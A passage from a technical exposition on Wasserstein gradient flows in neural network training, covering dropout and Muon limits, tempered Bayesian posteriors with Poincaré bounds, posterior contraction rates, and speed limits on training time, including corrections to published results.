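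These results assume that the inner weights lie in a bounded space and that the labels uniquely determine the teacher. Each step also requires solving a regression for the outer weights. The results differ from Na and Yang's because the training rule is different and a network of this kind can represent the target.

### When dropout leaves a flow

Dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) work out which limit training with dropout approaches as the width n grows. The limit depends on the learning rate η, measured in the flow's time units, and on the probability p of keeping a neuron. On average, η/p is the time between two updates of the same neuron, and np is the number of neurons updated per step.

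| Behaviour as n grows | Limit |
|---|---|
| η/p → 0, np → ∞ | Wasserstein gradient flow of the loss, with no trace of dropout |
| η/p → 0, np → 1/β | Wasserstein gradient flow of the loss plus β times a penalty on large neuron outputs |
| η → 0, η/p → α > 0, np → ∞ | Each neuron jumps at random times |
| η stays positive | Each neuron jumps with probability p at each step |

In a remaining critical case, η/p and np both have positive finite limits. The penalty in the second row is the usual theoretical explanation for why dropout helps, but it requires learning rates of order 1/n, which Chizat and colleagues call impractical.

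In the third row, each neuron still moves at the gradient-flow velocity on average, but the Wasserstein velocity can be completely different. In a short time h, a fraction h/α of the neurons jump a distance α‖∇V‖, where V is the first variation of the loss. The mean squared displacement is hα‖∇V‖², so the root-mean-square displacement is proportional to √h instead of h. The Wasserstein velocity is therefore infinite if all the neurons start at one point. A smooth density without gaps can have a finite velocity because nearby neurons may replace those that jump away, but the loss no longer determines that velocity. Chizat and colleagues prove convergence in the 1-Wasserstein distance, which uses displacement instead of its square, so their theorem does not give convergence of W₂ velocities.

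### The flow that corresponds to Muon

Muon is an optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It replaces the gradient with a matrix that has the same singular directions but equal singular values, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. *Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (Peyré, 2026) studies an idealised version without momentum or batch noise, in which the weight matrix has one row per neuron.

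The Muon version is a gradient flow for the Muon distance rather than W₂. Both distances depend on the matrix E[(y − x)(y − x)ᵀ], where x and y are drawn from a coupling of the two distributions. W₂² is the minimum of this matrix's trace over all couplings, and the squared Muon distance is the minimum of its largest eigenvalue. The Muon distance is at most W₂ and at least W₂/√d, where d is the number of weights per neuron. Under regularity assumptions, Peyré proves the dissipation identity with the Muon velocity in place of the Wasserstein velocity.

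The W₂ identity therefore fails for Muon, but we can bound the error. Let g be the gradient of the first variation, and let S = E[ggᵀ] have k non-zero eigenvalues. Peyré's formulas give a rate of loss decrease of (Tr S^½)² and a mean squared neuron speed of k times that. It follows that

√(rate of loss decrease) ≤ s ≤ √(k × rate of loss decrease)

If S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, plain gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate of 1.01 and has a mean squared speed of 1.01. Muon lowers it at a rate of 1.21 and has a mean squared speed of 2.42, so its Wasserstein velocity lies between 1.10 and 1.56.

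These formulas use a time scale on which steps shrink with the gradient. The usual Muon update has a fixed size, so it follows the same paths at a different speed, and both sides of the inequality must be converted to its time scale. Peyré's theorem also assumes that a sufficiently regular flow exists, so it does not automatically cover ReLU kinks or times when k changes. His experiments compare paths on separately scaled time axes, and he does not conclude from them which method is faster.

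### Large steps

With the loss (w − 3)² and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent multiplies w − 3 by 1 − 2η. At η = 1 a run that starts at 0 jumps to 6 and back forever, and above 1 it diverges. The continuous flow converges to 3 in every case. Smaller steps cause a milder error. With Langevin noise, the variance settles where V = (1 − 2η)²V + 2Dη, which gives

V = D/(2(1 − η))

The continuous theory predicts D/2. The true variance is 11% higher at η = 0.1 and twice as high at η = 0.5.

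### Noise that depends on position

If the temperature D(θ) varies with the parameters, the Taylor expansion above gives

v = −∇L − ∇D − D∇log q

The extra term −∇D pushes mass towards regions where the noise is weaker. Even when the loss is flat over a bounded interval, the runs settle at a density proportional to 1/D. The norm of v is still an upper bound on the Wasserstein velocity, but its square no longer equals the rate at which any free energy of the form above decreases.

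In one dimension there is a substitute. Since v is zero at the final density q_∞, we can write v = −D ∇log(q/q_∞), and then

d/dt KL(q‖q_∞) = −E[v²/D]

If D stays between D_min and D_max, the KL divergence falls at a rate between s²/D_max and s²/D_min. In several dimensions v may also circulate mass, so s² can be smaller than E[‖v‖²].

### Heavy tails

Heavy tails can make W₂ useless even when most runs converge. Suppose each batch multiplies the error w − 3 by 0.5 with probability 0.9 and by −3 with probability 0.1, as can happen when a few training inputs are much larger than the rest. The error of a typical run shrinks by about 40% per step, but the mean squared error grows by 12.5%, since 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.125. After 100 steps, the typical error has shrunk by a factor of about 10²², while the W₂ distance from a point mass at 3 has grown 361-fold because of runs too rare to appear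 in any realistic experiment. If the steps also include additive noise, the distribution approaches a stationary distribution with an infinite second moment, whose W₂ distance from any point mass is infinite.

### Momentum

With momentum, the rate at which the loss falls no longer determines the velocity. A run with momentum p and friction γ follows dw/dt = p and dp/dt = −γp − ∇L(w). It starts at rest, so its initial velocity is zero however steep the loss is. If the friction is low enough for it to overshoot the minimum, it is still moving when it passes through, although the loss is momentarily constant there. The total energy L + ½‖p‖² falls at the rate γ‖p‖². Averaging this rate over runs and dividing by γ gives their mean squared speed, whose square root is an upper bound on the Wasserstein velocity of the parameters.

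A full description of training with momentum needs the joint distribution of parameters and momenta, which does not follow a plain W₂ gradient flow. *Nonlinear kinetic Fokker-Planck equations as gradient flows of the free energy* describes noisy dynamics with momentum as steepest descent by applying a map to the distribution before each minimisation and replacing W₂ with a modified distance. In *Move on Muon*, Mustafi, Mukherjee and Bharath K. (2026) derive a damped Hamiltonian flow over pairs of parameters and momenta for a smoothed version of Muon with momentum. Muon's matrix rule determines the kinetic energy in this flow.

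## How fast a Bayesian posterior moves as evidence is added

To give a Bayesian posterior a velocity, we can add the evidence gradually. Let q_0 be the prior density and ℓ(θ) the log-likelihood of the data. Raising the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1 gives the tempered posterior

q_β(θ) ∝ q_0(θ) e^{βℓ(θ)}

This is the prior at β = 0 and the full posterior at β = 1, and varying β between 0 and 1 traces the geometric annealing path from earlier. With n independent observations, setting β = k/n gives them the total weight of k observations. Here β takes the place of time, so velocity is distance per unit of β, not per second of computation.

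### A bound on the velocity

Differentiating q_β gives ∂_β q = q(ℓ − E[ℓ]), where the average is over q_β. For any smooth function φ, the continuity equation then gives

E[∇φ·v] = d/dβ E[φ] = Cov(φ, ℓ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance is at most √(Var φ × Var ℓ). To get a bound on v, we need to control the variance of φ by its slope. The Poincaré inequality does this:

Var(φ) ≤ C E[‖∇φ‖²] for every smooth φ

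The smallest C for which it holds is the Poincaré constant of q_β. Since the smallest velocity field is a limit of gradients, we can let ∇φ approach v. The left side of the first equation becomes ‖v‖² and the bound on the right becomes √(C Var ℓ) ‖v‖, so

s(β) ≤ √(C × Var(ℓ))

Chen and Liu use this argument, and *Provable Benefit of Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Non-log-concave Sampling* (2024) has a version with an extra factor of 2 under the root. The variance of ℓ is large when plausible parameter values differ a lot in how well they fit the data, and the posterior does not move if they all fit equally well.

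Setting φ = ℓ shows that E[ℓ] rises at the rate Var(ℓ). The integral of Var(ℓ) over the path is therefore the total rise in E[ℓ], which equals KL(q_1‖q_0) + KL(q_0‖q_1). If C never exceeds C_max along the path, then

length² ≤ C_max × [KL(q_1‖q_0) + KL(q_0‖q_1)]

### What the Poincaré constant measures

The Poincaré constant C is large when a function can take very different values across a distribution while staying almost flat wherever there is much mass. For a Gaussian, C is the largest variance in any direction.

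Suppose the distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, with means −5 and 5 and standard deviation 1. A function that is 0 around −5 and 1 around 5 has a variance of about ¼, but its mean squared slope is tiny if it rises only near 0, where the density is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The rise that minimizes the mean squared slope gives a C of at least about 110,000, although the variance of the mixture is only 26. If the gap between the Gaussians were completely empty, C would be infinite. C is also infinite for a posterior over a finite list of candidates, and so is the posterior's velocity, as in the earlier two-point example.

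When the prior is Gaussian with variance c in every direction and the log-likelihood is concave, as in logistic regression, the negative log-density of each tempered posterior is at least as curved as the prior's, so C is at most c for every β. *Neural Sampling from Boltzmann Densities* (2024) gives a much weaker condition that still keeps C finite along the whole path. The density at each end of the path is written as proportional to e^{−V}, and V has to grow at least linearly far from the origin at both ends for the result to apply. But the estimate of C contains a factor e^{2M}, where M is the largest absolute value of V in a ball around the origin, so a finite C can still be too large to be useful.

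### A Gaussian posterior in numbers

Suppose the prior for θ is a standard Gaussian. We make 24 observations, each equal to θ plus standard Gaussian noise, and their average is 2. Up to a constant, ℓ(θ) = −12(θ − 2)². With P = 1 + 24β, the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2 − 2/P and variance 1/P. Differentiating the mean and the standard deviation gives

s² = 2304/P⁴ + 144/P³

For the bound, C = 1/P and Var(ℓ) = 2304/P³ + 288/P², so

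C × Var(ℓ) = 2304/P⁴ + 288/P³

The bound is exact for the first term, which comes from the movement of the mean, but it doubles the second, which comes from the change in spread. The bound is therefore at most √2 times the true velocity.

| β | Equivalent observations | Mean | Standard deviation | s | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| 1/24 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
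| 1/4 | 6 | 1.714 | 0.378 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 24 | 1.92 | 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.156 |

The velocity falls by a factor of about 400, and half of the movement happens during the first observation's worth of evidence. The path has a length of 2.10 and its ends are 2.08 apart, so tempering follows almost the shortest path here. The bound based on KL divergence is 7.7, which is loose mainly because it applies the prior's Poincaré constant to the whole path.

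### When mass has to change modes

The earlier example of a very long annealing path, from Chen and Liu, is also a Bayesian update. The prior is the d-dimensional Gaussian centred at −1 in every coordinate. The likelihood is proportional to 1 + e^{2Σθ_i}, so the posterior is an equal mixture of the prior and its mirror image.

For d = 100, the path is at least 647 long, although its ends are at most about 14 apart. That distance looks modest in 100 dimensions, since two independent draws from the prior are typically that far apart.

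Tempering shifts the mass between the modes quickly as β approaches 1. When d = 100, the second mode holds less than 0.01% of the mass at β = 0.95, about 12% at β = 0.99 and 50% at β = 1. The path is so long because all of this mass has to cross the nearly empty gap between the modes.

Chen and Liu's lemma applies the earlier lower bound on the velocity, which used the average of a smooth function χ, to a whole path. If the root mean square gradient of χ is at most ε all along the path, then

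length ≥ |change in E[χ]| / ε

For the two Gaussians, χ rises from 0 to 1 across the slab where |Σθ_i| ≤ d/2, with a slope of at most 2/√d. Every tempered density is at most the sum of the two Gaussian densities. The slab therefore never holds more than e^{−d/8} of the mass, so ε = (2/√d)e^{−d/16}. The average of χ rises from at most ¼ to ½, and dividing this change by ε gives a length of at least (√d/8)e^{d/16}.

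The true length is far greater. All the tempered posteriors are the same standard Gaussian perpendicular to the line through the two centres, so the problem is one-dimensional and the earlier formula v = −∂F/q applies, with the derivative taken in β. For d = 100, it gives a final velocity of about 3 × 10¹² and a length of about 2.7 × 10¹⁰. The lemma gives only 647 with this χ because the edges of the slab hold far more mass than its centre. The upper bound on the velocity, √(C × Var(ℓ)), is nearly exact at β = 1, where Var(ℓ) is about 10,200 and C is about 10²¹.

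An empty gap between modes doesn't make the velocity large if no mass has to cross it. *Understanding Simulated Annealing* (2026) points out that, in discrete state spaces, the action can stay finite for completely separated modes with equal, constant weights, even though no Poincaré inequality holds. The Poincaré constant covers the worst possible φ, whereas the velocity depends only on how φ varies together with ℓ. For example, if the prior is the mixture with means ±5 and ℓ(θ) = −12(|θ| − 5)², which sharpens both modes equally, the initial velocity is about 12, but the Poincaré bound is at least 5,600.

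So the tempered path from prior to posterior can be long even when the W₂ distance between them is small. A small distance means that some short path exists, such as the displacement interpolation, but constructing that path requires already knowing the posterior. A better check is to estimate each mode's mass at several values of β, along with the probability δ of the gap between modes. If a mass Δ changes modes and χ can cross the gap with a slope of at most M, the tempered path has length at least Δ/(M√δ). For example, if 10% of the mass crosses a gap with M = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the length is at least 100.

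This length adds to the work of methods that move samples continuously from prior to posterior. A method that reweights its samples can change the modes' masses without moving the samples, as long as it already has some in every mode.

### Annealing each mode separately

Chen and Liu's remedy combines transport within modes with reweighting between them. A preliminary search finds the modes and fits a mixture of simple distributions b_j with weights a_j. The method then divides the target's density at each point among the components in proportion to a_j b_j, which splits the target exactly into parts p_j with weights w_j. A separate annealing path leads from each b_j to its p_j, while the weights stay at a_j. Importance sampling then estimates the correct weights w_j.

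If C_j bounds the Poincaré constant along the j-th path, the combined path satisfies

length² ≤ Σ_j a_j C_j [KL(p_j‖b_j) + KL(b_j‖p_j)]

The distance between modes does not appear. The method avoids the long path by starting from a mixture that already covers the modes and stopping at a distribution that may still give them the wrong weights.

Chen and Liu compared the componentwise method with a single flow trained on the ordinary annealing path, using a ten-dimensional target with two modes of mass 0.8 and 0.2. Both methods started with nearly equal masses in the two modes. When the modes were far apart, the single flow left most samples in the mode where they began and got the masses wrong. Its measured transport length was similar to the componentwise method's only because it had failed to move the mass. A short measured path is therefore reassuring only if the final samples also match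 the target.

The componentwise method depends on the preliminary search to find the modes. For a hidden Markov model with 29 parameters, it reached every mode in 88% of runs, as often as the mixture it started from. When the search finds the modes, the method can improve greatly on that mixture. For a topic model with 502 parameters, the effective sample size (the number of samples that remain useful after importance weighting) was 97% of the actual number, compared with 0.3% for the starting mixture.

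### How far the posterior moves when the data change

The same argument can bound how far the posterior moves when the data change instead of their weight. Dolera and Mainini developed the argument in *Lipschitz continuity of probability kernels in the optimal transport framework* (2020) to study whether small measurement errors can move a posterior far. Dolera, Favaro and Mainini then applied it to large samples in *A New Approach to Posterior Contraction Rates via Wasserstein Dynamics* (2020).

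The posterior can be treated as a function of the distribution γ of the observations. The log-likelihood of n observations is n times the average of log f(x|θ) over γ, where f is the model's density. If γ is the sample's empirical distribution, this gives the usual posterior, but γ can also be the true distribution that generated the data.

Now move γ along a shortest path from one data distribution to another, and let g(θ) be the rate at which the average log-likelihood changes. The earlier bound becomes s ≤ n√(C × Var(g)). Applying the Poincaré inequality again, this time to g, gives s ≤ nC (E[‖∇g‖²])^½. The slope of g is at most the Wasserstein velocity of the data times the root mean square of the mixed derivative ∂²log f/∂θ∂x over the data. If K bounds the root mean square of this derivative over both data and parameters, then

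W₂(posterior, new posterior) ≤ nCK × W₂(data, new data)

Here C and K must hold for all data distributions along the path. In regular models, more data make the posterior narrower, so C falls like 1/n and offsets the factor n. In the Gaussian example, C = 1/25 and K = 1, so nCK = 0.96. Adding 0.5 to all 24 observations moves the posterior by 0.48, which equals the bound.

### Contraction rates

A contraction rate describes how quickly the posterior concentrates around the true parameter θ_0 as the number of observations n grows. It is a sequence ε_n such that the posterior mass further than M_n ε_n from θ_0 tends to zero whenever M_n tends to infinity. The expected W₂ distance from the posterior to a point mass at θ_0 is such a rate. In the Gaussian example with θ_0 = 2, the root mean square W₂ distance to that point mass is 0.29 for 24 observations and 0.14 for 99.

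Dolera, Favaro and Mainini (2022), in *Strong posterior contraction rates via Wasserstein dynamics*, use the triangle inequality to split the expected distance between the posterior and θ_0 into three parts. The first is the distance to θ_0 from the posterior we would get if the data matched their true distribution. It falls like n^(−1/2) in regular models with finitely many parameters. The second is nCK times the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution. The third covers the rare samples to which the Lipschitz bound does not apply.

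The second part can be a problem, because a sample of n ten-dimensional observations approaches its true distribution in W₂ at a rate of only n^(−1/10). But the posterior often depends on the data only through the averages of a few fixed features, which converge at a rate of n^(−1/2). For such models, under regularity conditions, Dolera and colleagues obtain the optimal contraction rate of n^(−1/2), regardless of the prior.

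With infinitely many parameters, the prior does affect the rate. One example in the paper estimates a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 by putting a Gaussian prior on its logarithm, up to a constant. The prior variance of the k-th coefficient falls like k^{−(1+a)}, so a larger a means a smoother prior. The data constrain the coefficients with large k only weakly, which makes C fall more slowly than 1/n. If the prior is centred on the truth, the rate is n^{−(a−1)/(2(a+3))}, or n^(−0.4) for a = 17.

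If the squared errors of the prior mean fall like k^{−(1+c)}, there is another term of order n^{−c/(2(a+3))}. For a = 17 and c = 2 this is n^(−0.05), and halving it takes about a million times as many observations. A smoother prior makes this term shrink more slowly, although it makes the first term shrink faster.

The finite-dimensional results require the expected fit to be clearly worse everywhere away from θ_0. Neural network weights don't meet this condition, because reordering the hidden units can give a distant parameter vector that makes identical predictions. As n grows, the posterior probability between these equivalent modes shrinks, so C can grow exponentially instead of falling like 1/n.

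## Bounding how fast training can go

The earlier inequality W₂² ≤ duration × action gives a lower bound on training time if we divide by the action:

duration ≥ W₂(q_0, q_T)² / action

Physicists call an inequality of this kind a speed limit. For gradient descent without noise, in the limit of small steps, the action equals the fall in average training loss by the dissipation identity, so

duration ≥ W₂(q_0, q_T)² / (fall in average training loss)

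For a single run from a known start, W₂ is the straight-line distance between the first and last parameter vectors, so an experimenter needs only those two vectors and the loss curve to compute the bound.

In the earlier example with loss (w − 3)² and a standard Gaussian start, W₂² is 10(1 − e^{−2T})² after a time T, and the loss has fallen by 10(1 − e^{−4T}). Their ratio is tanh T. The bound is therefore 0.76 for a run of duration 1 and 0.9999 for a run of duration 5, and it stays below 1 however long the run lasts.

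The bound is exact when the distribution moves along a shortest path at constant speed. For gradient descent, this means the gradient's length stays constant along the path. Suppose a run starts at w = 0 and has to reach 3 while its loss falls from 9 to 0. With the loss 3|w − 3|, it moves at speed 3 and arrives at time 1, which equals the bound of 9/9, so no loss with the same total fall would let it arrive sooner. With the loss (w − 3)², it slows down as it approaches 3 and takes 2.3 units of time to cover 99% of the distance.

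The bound depends on the end point, so we can use it to assess a finished run. To forecast training time with it, we would need to know in advance how far away the solution is.

### Entropy production

In physics, the speed limit usually contains the entropy production, which measures how far a random process is from looking the same forwards and backwards in time. Let R be the average log ratio between the probability of a run's path and the probability of the same path in reverse:

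R = E[ log( P(path) / P(reversed path) ) ]

For Langevin dynamics at temperature D, we can compute R step by step. A step δ and its reverse −δ have Gaussian probabilities whose log ratio is −δ·∇L/D, with the gradient averaged over the two ends of the step. This is the fall in loss over the step, divided by D. The starting points of the forward and reversed paths contribute log q_0(θ_0) − log q_T(θ_T), whose average is the gain in entropy. The sum is the fall in free energy divided by D, and that fall equals the action. Hence

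R = action / D and duration ≥ W₂² / (D R)

In the earlier table for the quadratic loss at D = 0.5, free energy falls by 9.24 between times 0 and 1, so R is about 18.5. W₂² over the same interval is 6.97, which gives a lower bound of 0.75 on the duration. The actual duration is 1.

Once the distribution has settled, R stops growing even though the runs keep moving, because each path is then as likely as its reverse. Without noise, R is infinite because the loss never rises during a run, but D × R stays finite and equals the fall in loss. Neither R nor D × R measures the heat or electricity of the computer that does the training.

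*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* describes the inequality the other way round, as a minimum on the entropy that a transformation produces if it has to finish in a given time. Physicists had already used such limits to show that modern processors write bits at close to the best possible rate. Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, applied them to neural networks. Their symbol W₂ stands for the squared distance, so their formula looks different from the one above but agrees with it. They also expand the action of Langevin dynamics as

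∫ E[ ‖∇L‖² − 2D ∇·∇L + D² ‖∇log q‖² ] dt

When the noise is weak, the squared gradient dominates, and the largest correction comes from the average curvature of the loss.

### One mode of a quadratic loss

Near a minimum, most smooth losses look quadratic, and a quadratic loss splits into independent directions, or modes. In a mode with eigenvalue λ, the loss is ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the minimum. A run that starts a distance r away has moved r(1 − e^{−λT}) after time T, and its loss has fallen by ½λr²(1 − e^{−2λT}). With x = λT, the speed limit is

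duration ≥ (2/λ) tanh(x/2)

Seroussi and colleagues call the actual duration divided by the bound the inefficiency. Here it is

(x/2) coth(x/2)

| x = λ × duration | Share of the distance covered | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 63% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

A training run is close to the limit if it stops early but far from it if it continues refining the solution. The inefficiency eventually grows in proportion to the run's duration.

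Seroussi and colleagues' main text leaves out the factor ½ in the fall in loss, which doubles the inefficiency. The inefficiency of a very short run then comes out as 2, when it should be 1 because any smooth flow moves in a nearly straight line at nearly constant speed over a short enough time. The derivation in their appendix includes the ½.

### Linear regression

The first case study is a linear model with d weights and n training examples. The inputs have independent coordinates, which we can take to have variance 1, and a "teacher" with the same architecture produces the labels. Let a be the mean squared length of the teacher's weights and b that of the starting weights. Training follows Langevin dynamics until the distribution over weights stops changing. The weight decay is chosen so that the starting distribution would stay the same without data. The learning rate is 1/n.

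Seroussi and colleagues give the bound in four limits, and two of them need correcting.

| Limit | Published bound | Recomputed bound |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2(1 + a/b) | 2 if n ≥ d, otherwise 2n/d |
| Many more examples than weights | 2a/b | 2 |
| Very strong noise | 0 | 0 |
| Many more weights than examples, with noise | 0 | 0 |

In the noiseless case with n ≥ d, every run ends at the teacher's weights. The starting weights are independent of the teacher's, so the mean squared distance between them is a + b. The initial loss per example is half the mean squared error, or (a + b)/2, and it falls to zero. The ratio of squared distance to loss decrease is 2. If n < d, the data determine only n of the d directions, so the runs cover a fraction n/d of the squared distance, but the loss still falls by (a + b)/2.

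The published formula for the entropy production omits the teacher's share of the initial loss, a/2, so it divides by b/2 instead of (a + b)/2. With many more examples than weights, that formula also gives 2(1 + a/b), but the published limit is 2a/b.

Seroussi and colleagues conclude that strong regularisation and large teacher weights slow learning, but the corrected bound depends on neither in these two limits. They also report that the result depends on whether the noise is taken to zero before or after the number of weights is taken to infinity, but the recomputed bound is zero in both orders. Their observation that noise does not affect the bound when examples are plentiful still holds.

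Under very strong noise, the bound is zero because the final distribution is almost the same as the starting one. A low speed limit can therefore mean there was little to learn from the data.

### Wide networks in the kernel regime

A very wide network with suitably scaled weights can fit its training data while its weights barely move. Its outputs then depend almost linearly on the weights, and training splits into independent modes. These modes are the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entry for two training examples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors over the training set, and its eigenvalue λ is the rate at which training removes that pattern.

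If Δ_λ is the initial error in a mode, the squared distance that the weights travel is

Σ_λ Δ_λ² (1 − e^{−λT})² / λ

and the loss falls by

½ Σ_λ Δ_λ² (1 − e^{−2λT})

The distance has an extra factor 1/λ, so slow modes contribute far more to the distance than to the fall in loss.

Seroussi and colleagues assume that the k-th eigenvalue is k^{−α} and that the squared error in the k-th mode is k^{−δ}. The duration is proportional to the time that the slowest of the n modes needs. The inefficiency then behaves in one of two ways, provided that |1 − δ| is less than α:

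- If δ < 1, the errors are spread fairly evenly over the modes. The fall in loss and the distance both come mostly from slow modes, and the inefficiency approaches a constant as the dataset grows.
- If δ > 1, a few fast modes hold most of the error. The loss falls early, while most of the distance remains. The inefficiency grows like n^{δ−1}.

The table gives the inefficiency for α = 1 and a duration of 1/λ_n, where λ_n is the smallest eigenvalue.

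| δ | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 245 |

Seroussi and colleagues call learning optimal "in a scaling sense" when the ratio of training time to the bound does not depend on the amount of data, as in the top row, even if that ratio is not 1.

The regime depends on the labels and the network's initial outputs. If the initial outputs are much larger than the labels, the initial error is mostly the output of a random network. Seroussi and colleagues argue that δ is then about equal to α. They observe α = 1, which puts this case on the boundary between the regimes.

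Inefficiency can come from a winding path or from uneven speed. In the kernel regime, the path's length and the straight-line distance grow at the same rate with T, so any growth in inefficiency comes from uneven speed.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

To test whether a real network behaves this way, Seroussi and colleagues trained Myrtle-5, a convolutional network with five trainable layers and 128 channels. They trained it on the first 500, 1,250, 2,500 or 5,000 images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used squared error, computed each gradient over the whole training set, and trained for 200,000 epochs from six random seeds. With learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, small enough to stay close to the continuous flow, each run lasted between 2 and 20 units of flow time. The final test accuracy was about 30% with 500 images and 47% with 5,000, compared with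 10% for guessing.

Each seed's inefficiency was computed from the straight-line distance in weight space and the fall in loss. This treats every run as a moving point mass, so the experiment measures the efficiency of individual runs, not how the distribution over seeds spreads or narrows.

At the very start, the loss fell steeply while the accuracy hardly changed, so Seroussi and colleagues measured the inefficiency from two starting points. The cold start is the initialisation. The warm start is the first time the test accuracy, averaged over seeds, reached 12%, which was epoch 2,000 for the runs with 2,500 images.

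Most of the inefficiency from the cold start came from the early fall in loss, which Seroussi and colleagues traced to the few largest eigenvalues of the kernel. At the warm start, the remaining error was spread more evenly over the modes, and the inefficiency from then on was a roughly constant factor of order one that did not grow markedly with training time or dataset size. The path through weight space was also longer than the straight line by only a factor of order one. The kernel of this network changed during training, so the theory applies only approximately, and Seroussi and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement.

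Two modes are enough to reproduce the difference between the starts. Suppose one has eigenvalue 100 and squared error 100, and the other has eigenvalue 1 and squared error 1. After one unit of time, the squared distance is 1.40 and the loss has fallen by 50.4, almost all of it in the fast mode during the first few hundredths of a unit. The inefficiency is 36. If we measure only from the point when the fast mode has converged, a run of the same duration has an inefficiency of 1.08.

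The choice of warm start therefore strongly affects the result. Leaving out the early fall is reasonable if it takes little time and the network learns little about the classes during it, as seems to be the case here. But the finding that training is near-optimal then applies only to the later phase, for one architecture on small datasets.

"Optimal" also means only that a run at the speed limit could not have taken a faster route between the same two points for the same fall in loss. Training might still reach an equally good solution closer to the start, or the same solution with larger steps.

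### Does rescaling the loss defeat the bound?

If we multiply the loss by 10, gradient flow takes the same path ten times as fast. The loss also falls ten times as far, so the bound shrinks by a factor of ten. A large enough multiple makes the bound as small as we like, so it sets a minimum time only for a fixed scaling of the loss.

Seroussi and colleagues accept this but reply that the inefficiency is unaffected, because the duration and the bound shrink together. They add that a real optimiser takes discrete steps, which stop following the flow when the gradients are too large and eventually diverge. The largest usable step sets a scale for the loss, although we cannot determine that scale from the continuous theory.

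For a smooth loss, we can work out that scale. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the learning rate η is less than 2/M. A step of gradient descent then lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L‖². The step has length η‖∇L‖, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared distance covered in K steps is at most K times the sum of the squared step lengths. Combining the two gives

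K ≥ (1 − ηM/2) W₂² / (η × fall in average loss)

The right side is smaller for larger η. If η is at most 1/M, as in most convergence proofs, then

K ≥ M W₂² / (2 × fall in average loss)

Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies both M and the fall in loss by 10, so this bound does not change. For the loss (w − 3)² and a run from w = 0 to w = 3, M is 2 and the bound is one step, which gradient descent achieves with η = ½.

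In the two-mode example, M is 100 because of the fast mode. With η = 0.01, gradient descent removes the fast error in one step and then needs 100 more to cover 63% of the distance in the slow mode. The lower bound on the number of steps for this slow part is 46. The slow mode takes many steps because the fast mode limits the step size, which the continuous speed limit doesn't account for.

This step count applies to plain gradient descent, not to optimisers such as Adam and Muon that rescale the gradient.

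### Okanohara's epistemic speed limit

In January 2026, Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, proposed an "epistemic speed limit" as a general law of learning. Time runs from 0 to 1, and Σ is the action, which Okanohara calls the epistemic entropy production. The theorem has three parts:

1. The fall in free energy equals Σ.
2. Σ ≥ W₂(q_0, q_1)².
3. The fall in average loss is at least W₂² + D × (fall in entropy).

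For a run of duration T, W₂² is replaced by W₂²/T. In the quadratic example with D = 0.5 and T = 1, the loss falls by 9.57, and the right side of part 3 is 6.97 + 0.33 = 7.30.

Part 2 follows directly from the Benamou–Brenier formula, since Σ is defined as the action. It holds for any path with a velocity field, whatever the training method, so the paper's claim that the limit is independent of the learning algorithm is correct for this part.

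Parts 1 and 3 require Langevin dynamics with a fixed loss and a fixed temperature. For example, suppose a run has reached the minimum of (w − 3)², and we then train it on (w − 5)² until it has moved a distance of almost 2. Part 3 would require the first loss to fall, but it rises by almost 4.

A sequel, Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II*, which the author revised substantially in September 2026, gives the general balance. Let the velocity be m times the gradient-flow velocity, where the factor m is called the mobility. Then

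dF/dt = E[∂L/∂t] − H dD/dt − E[‖v‖²]/m

where H is the entropy. The first two terms come from changing the loss and the temperature. If both are fixed and m is constant, the fall in free energy is the action divided by m, and it equals the action only for m = 1.

With a fixed loss and temperature, the fall in free energy depends only on the endpoints, so slower training between the same endpoints doesn't reduce it. For example, halving the mobility doubles the duration and halves the action, but the fall in free energy doesn't change. The first paper describes a trade-off in which more time allows less irreversible dissipation, but achieving this for the same endpoints requires changing the loss or the temperature during training.

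Okanohara suggests that curriculum learning, which orders the training examples from easy to hard, and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, work because they reduce entropy production. Okanohara also expects high entropy production to appear as instability, sensitivity to hyperparameters and poor reproducibility. The paper contains no experiments on these claims, and the theorem does not imply them. The bound compares ways of getting from one given distribution to another. How much trained networks differ between seeds depends only on the final distribution, so two procedures with the same endpoints are equally reproducible, even if their actions are very different.

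An experimenter could test the claim about curricula by training with and without a curriculum, checking that the final distributions agree, and comparing the actions. A lower action with the curriculum would still not show that the curriculum worked because it lowered the action.

The inequality does not support the paper's further claim that explosive growth in intelligence would need vanishing entropy production, unlimited time or a breakdown of the theory's assumptions. It implies that fast movement needs a large action, but it puts no upper limit on the action. As the revised sequel points out, equating the action with physical entropy production or with computation requires a separate model.

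The first version of the sequel also attributed catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, to excess entropy production. The revision withdraws that inference and gives counterexamples. If every run moves by the same vector and then back again, the action is positive and W₂ between the initial and final distributions is zero, but the distribution has lost none of its spread. A Gaussian can also lose spread with no excess action, by shrinking along a shortest path at constant speed. The revision also reports a small pilot experiment that tested whether a measure based on the optimiser's internal state predicts how quickly a network learns its next task. Over 20 steps, the plain gradient norm predicted progress better than that measure for all five seeds.

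### A limit on information instead of distance

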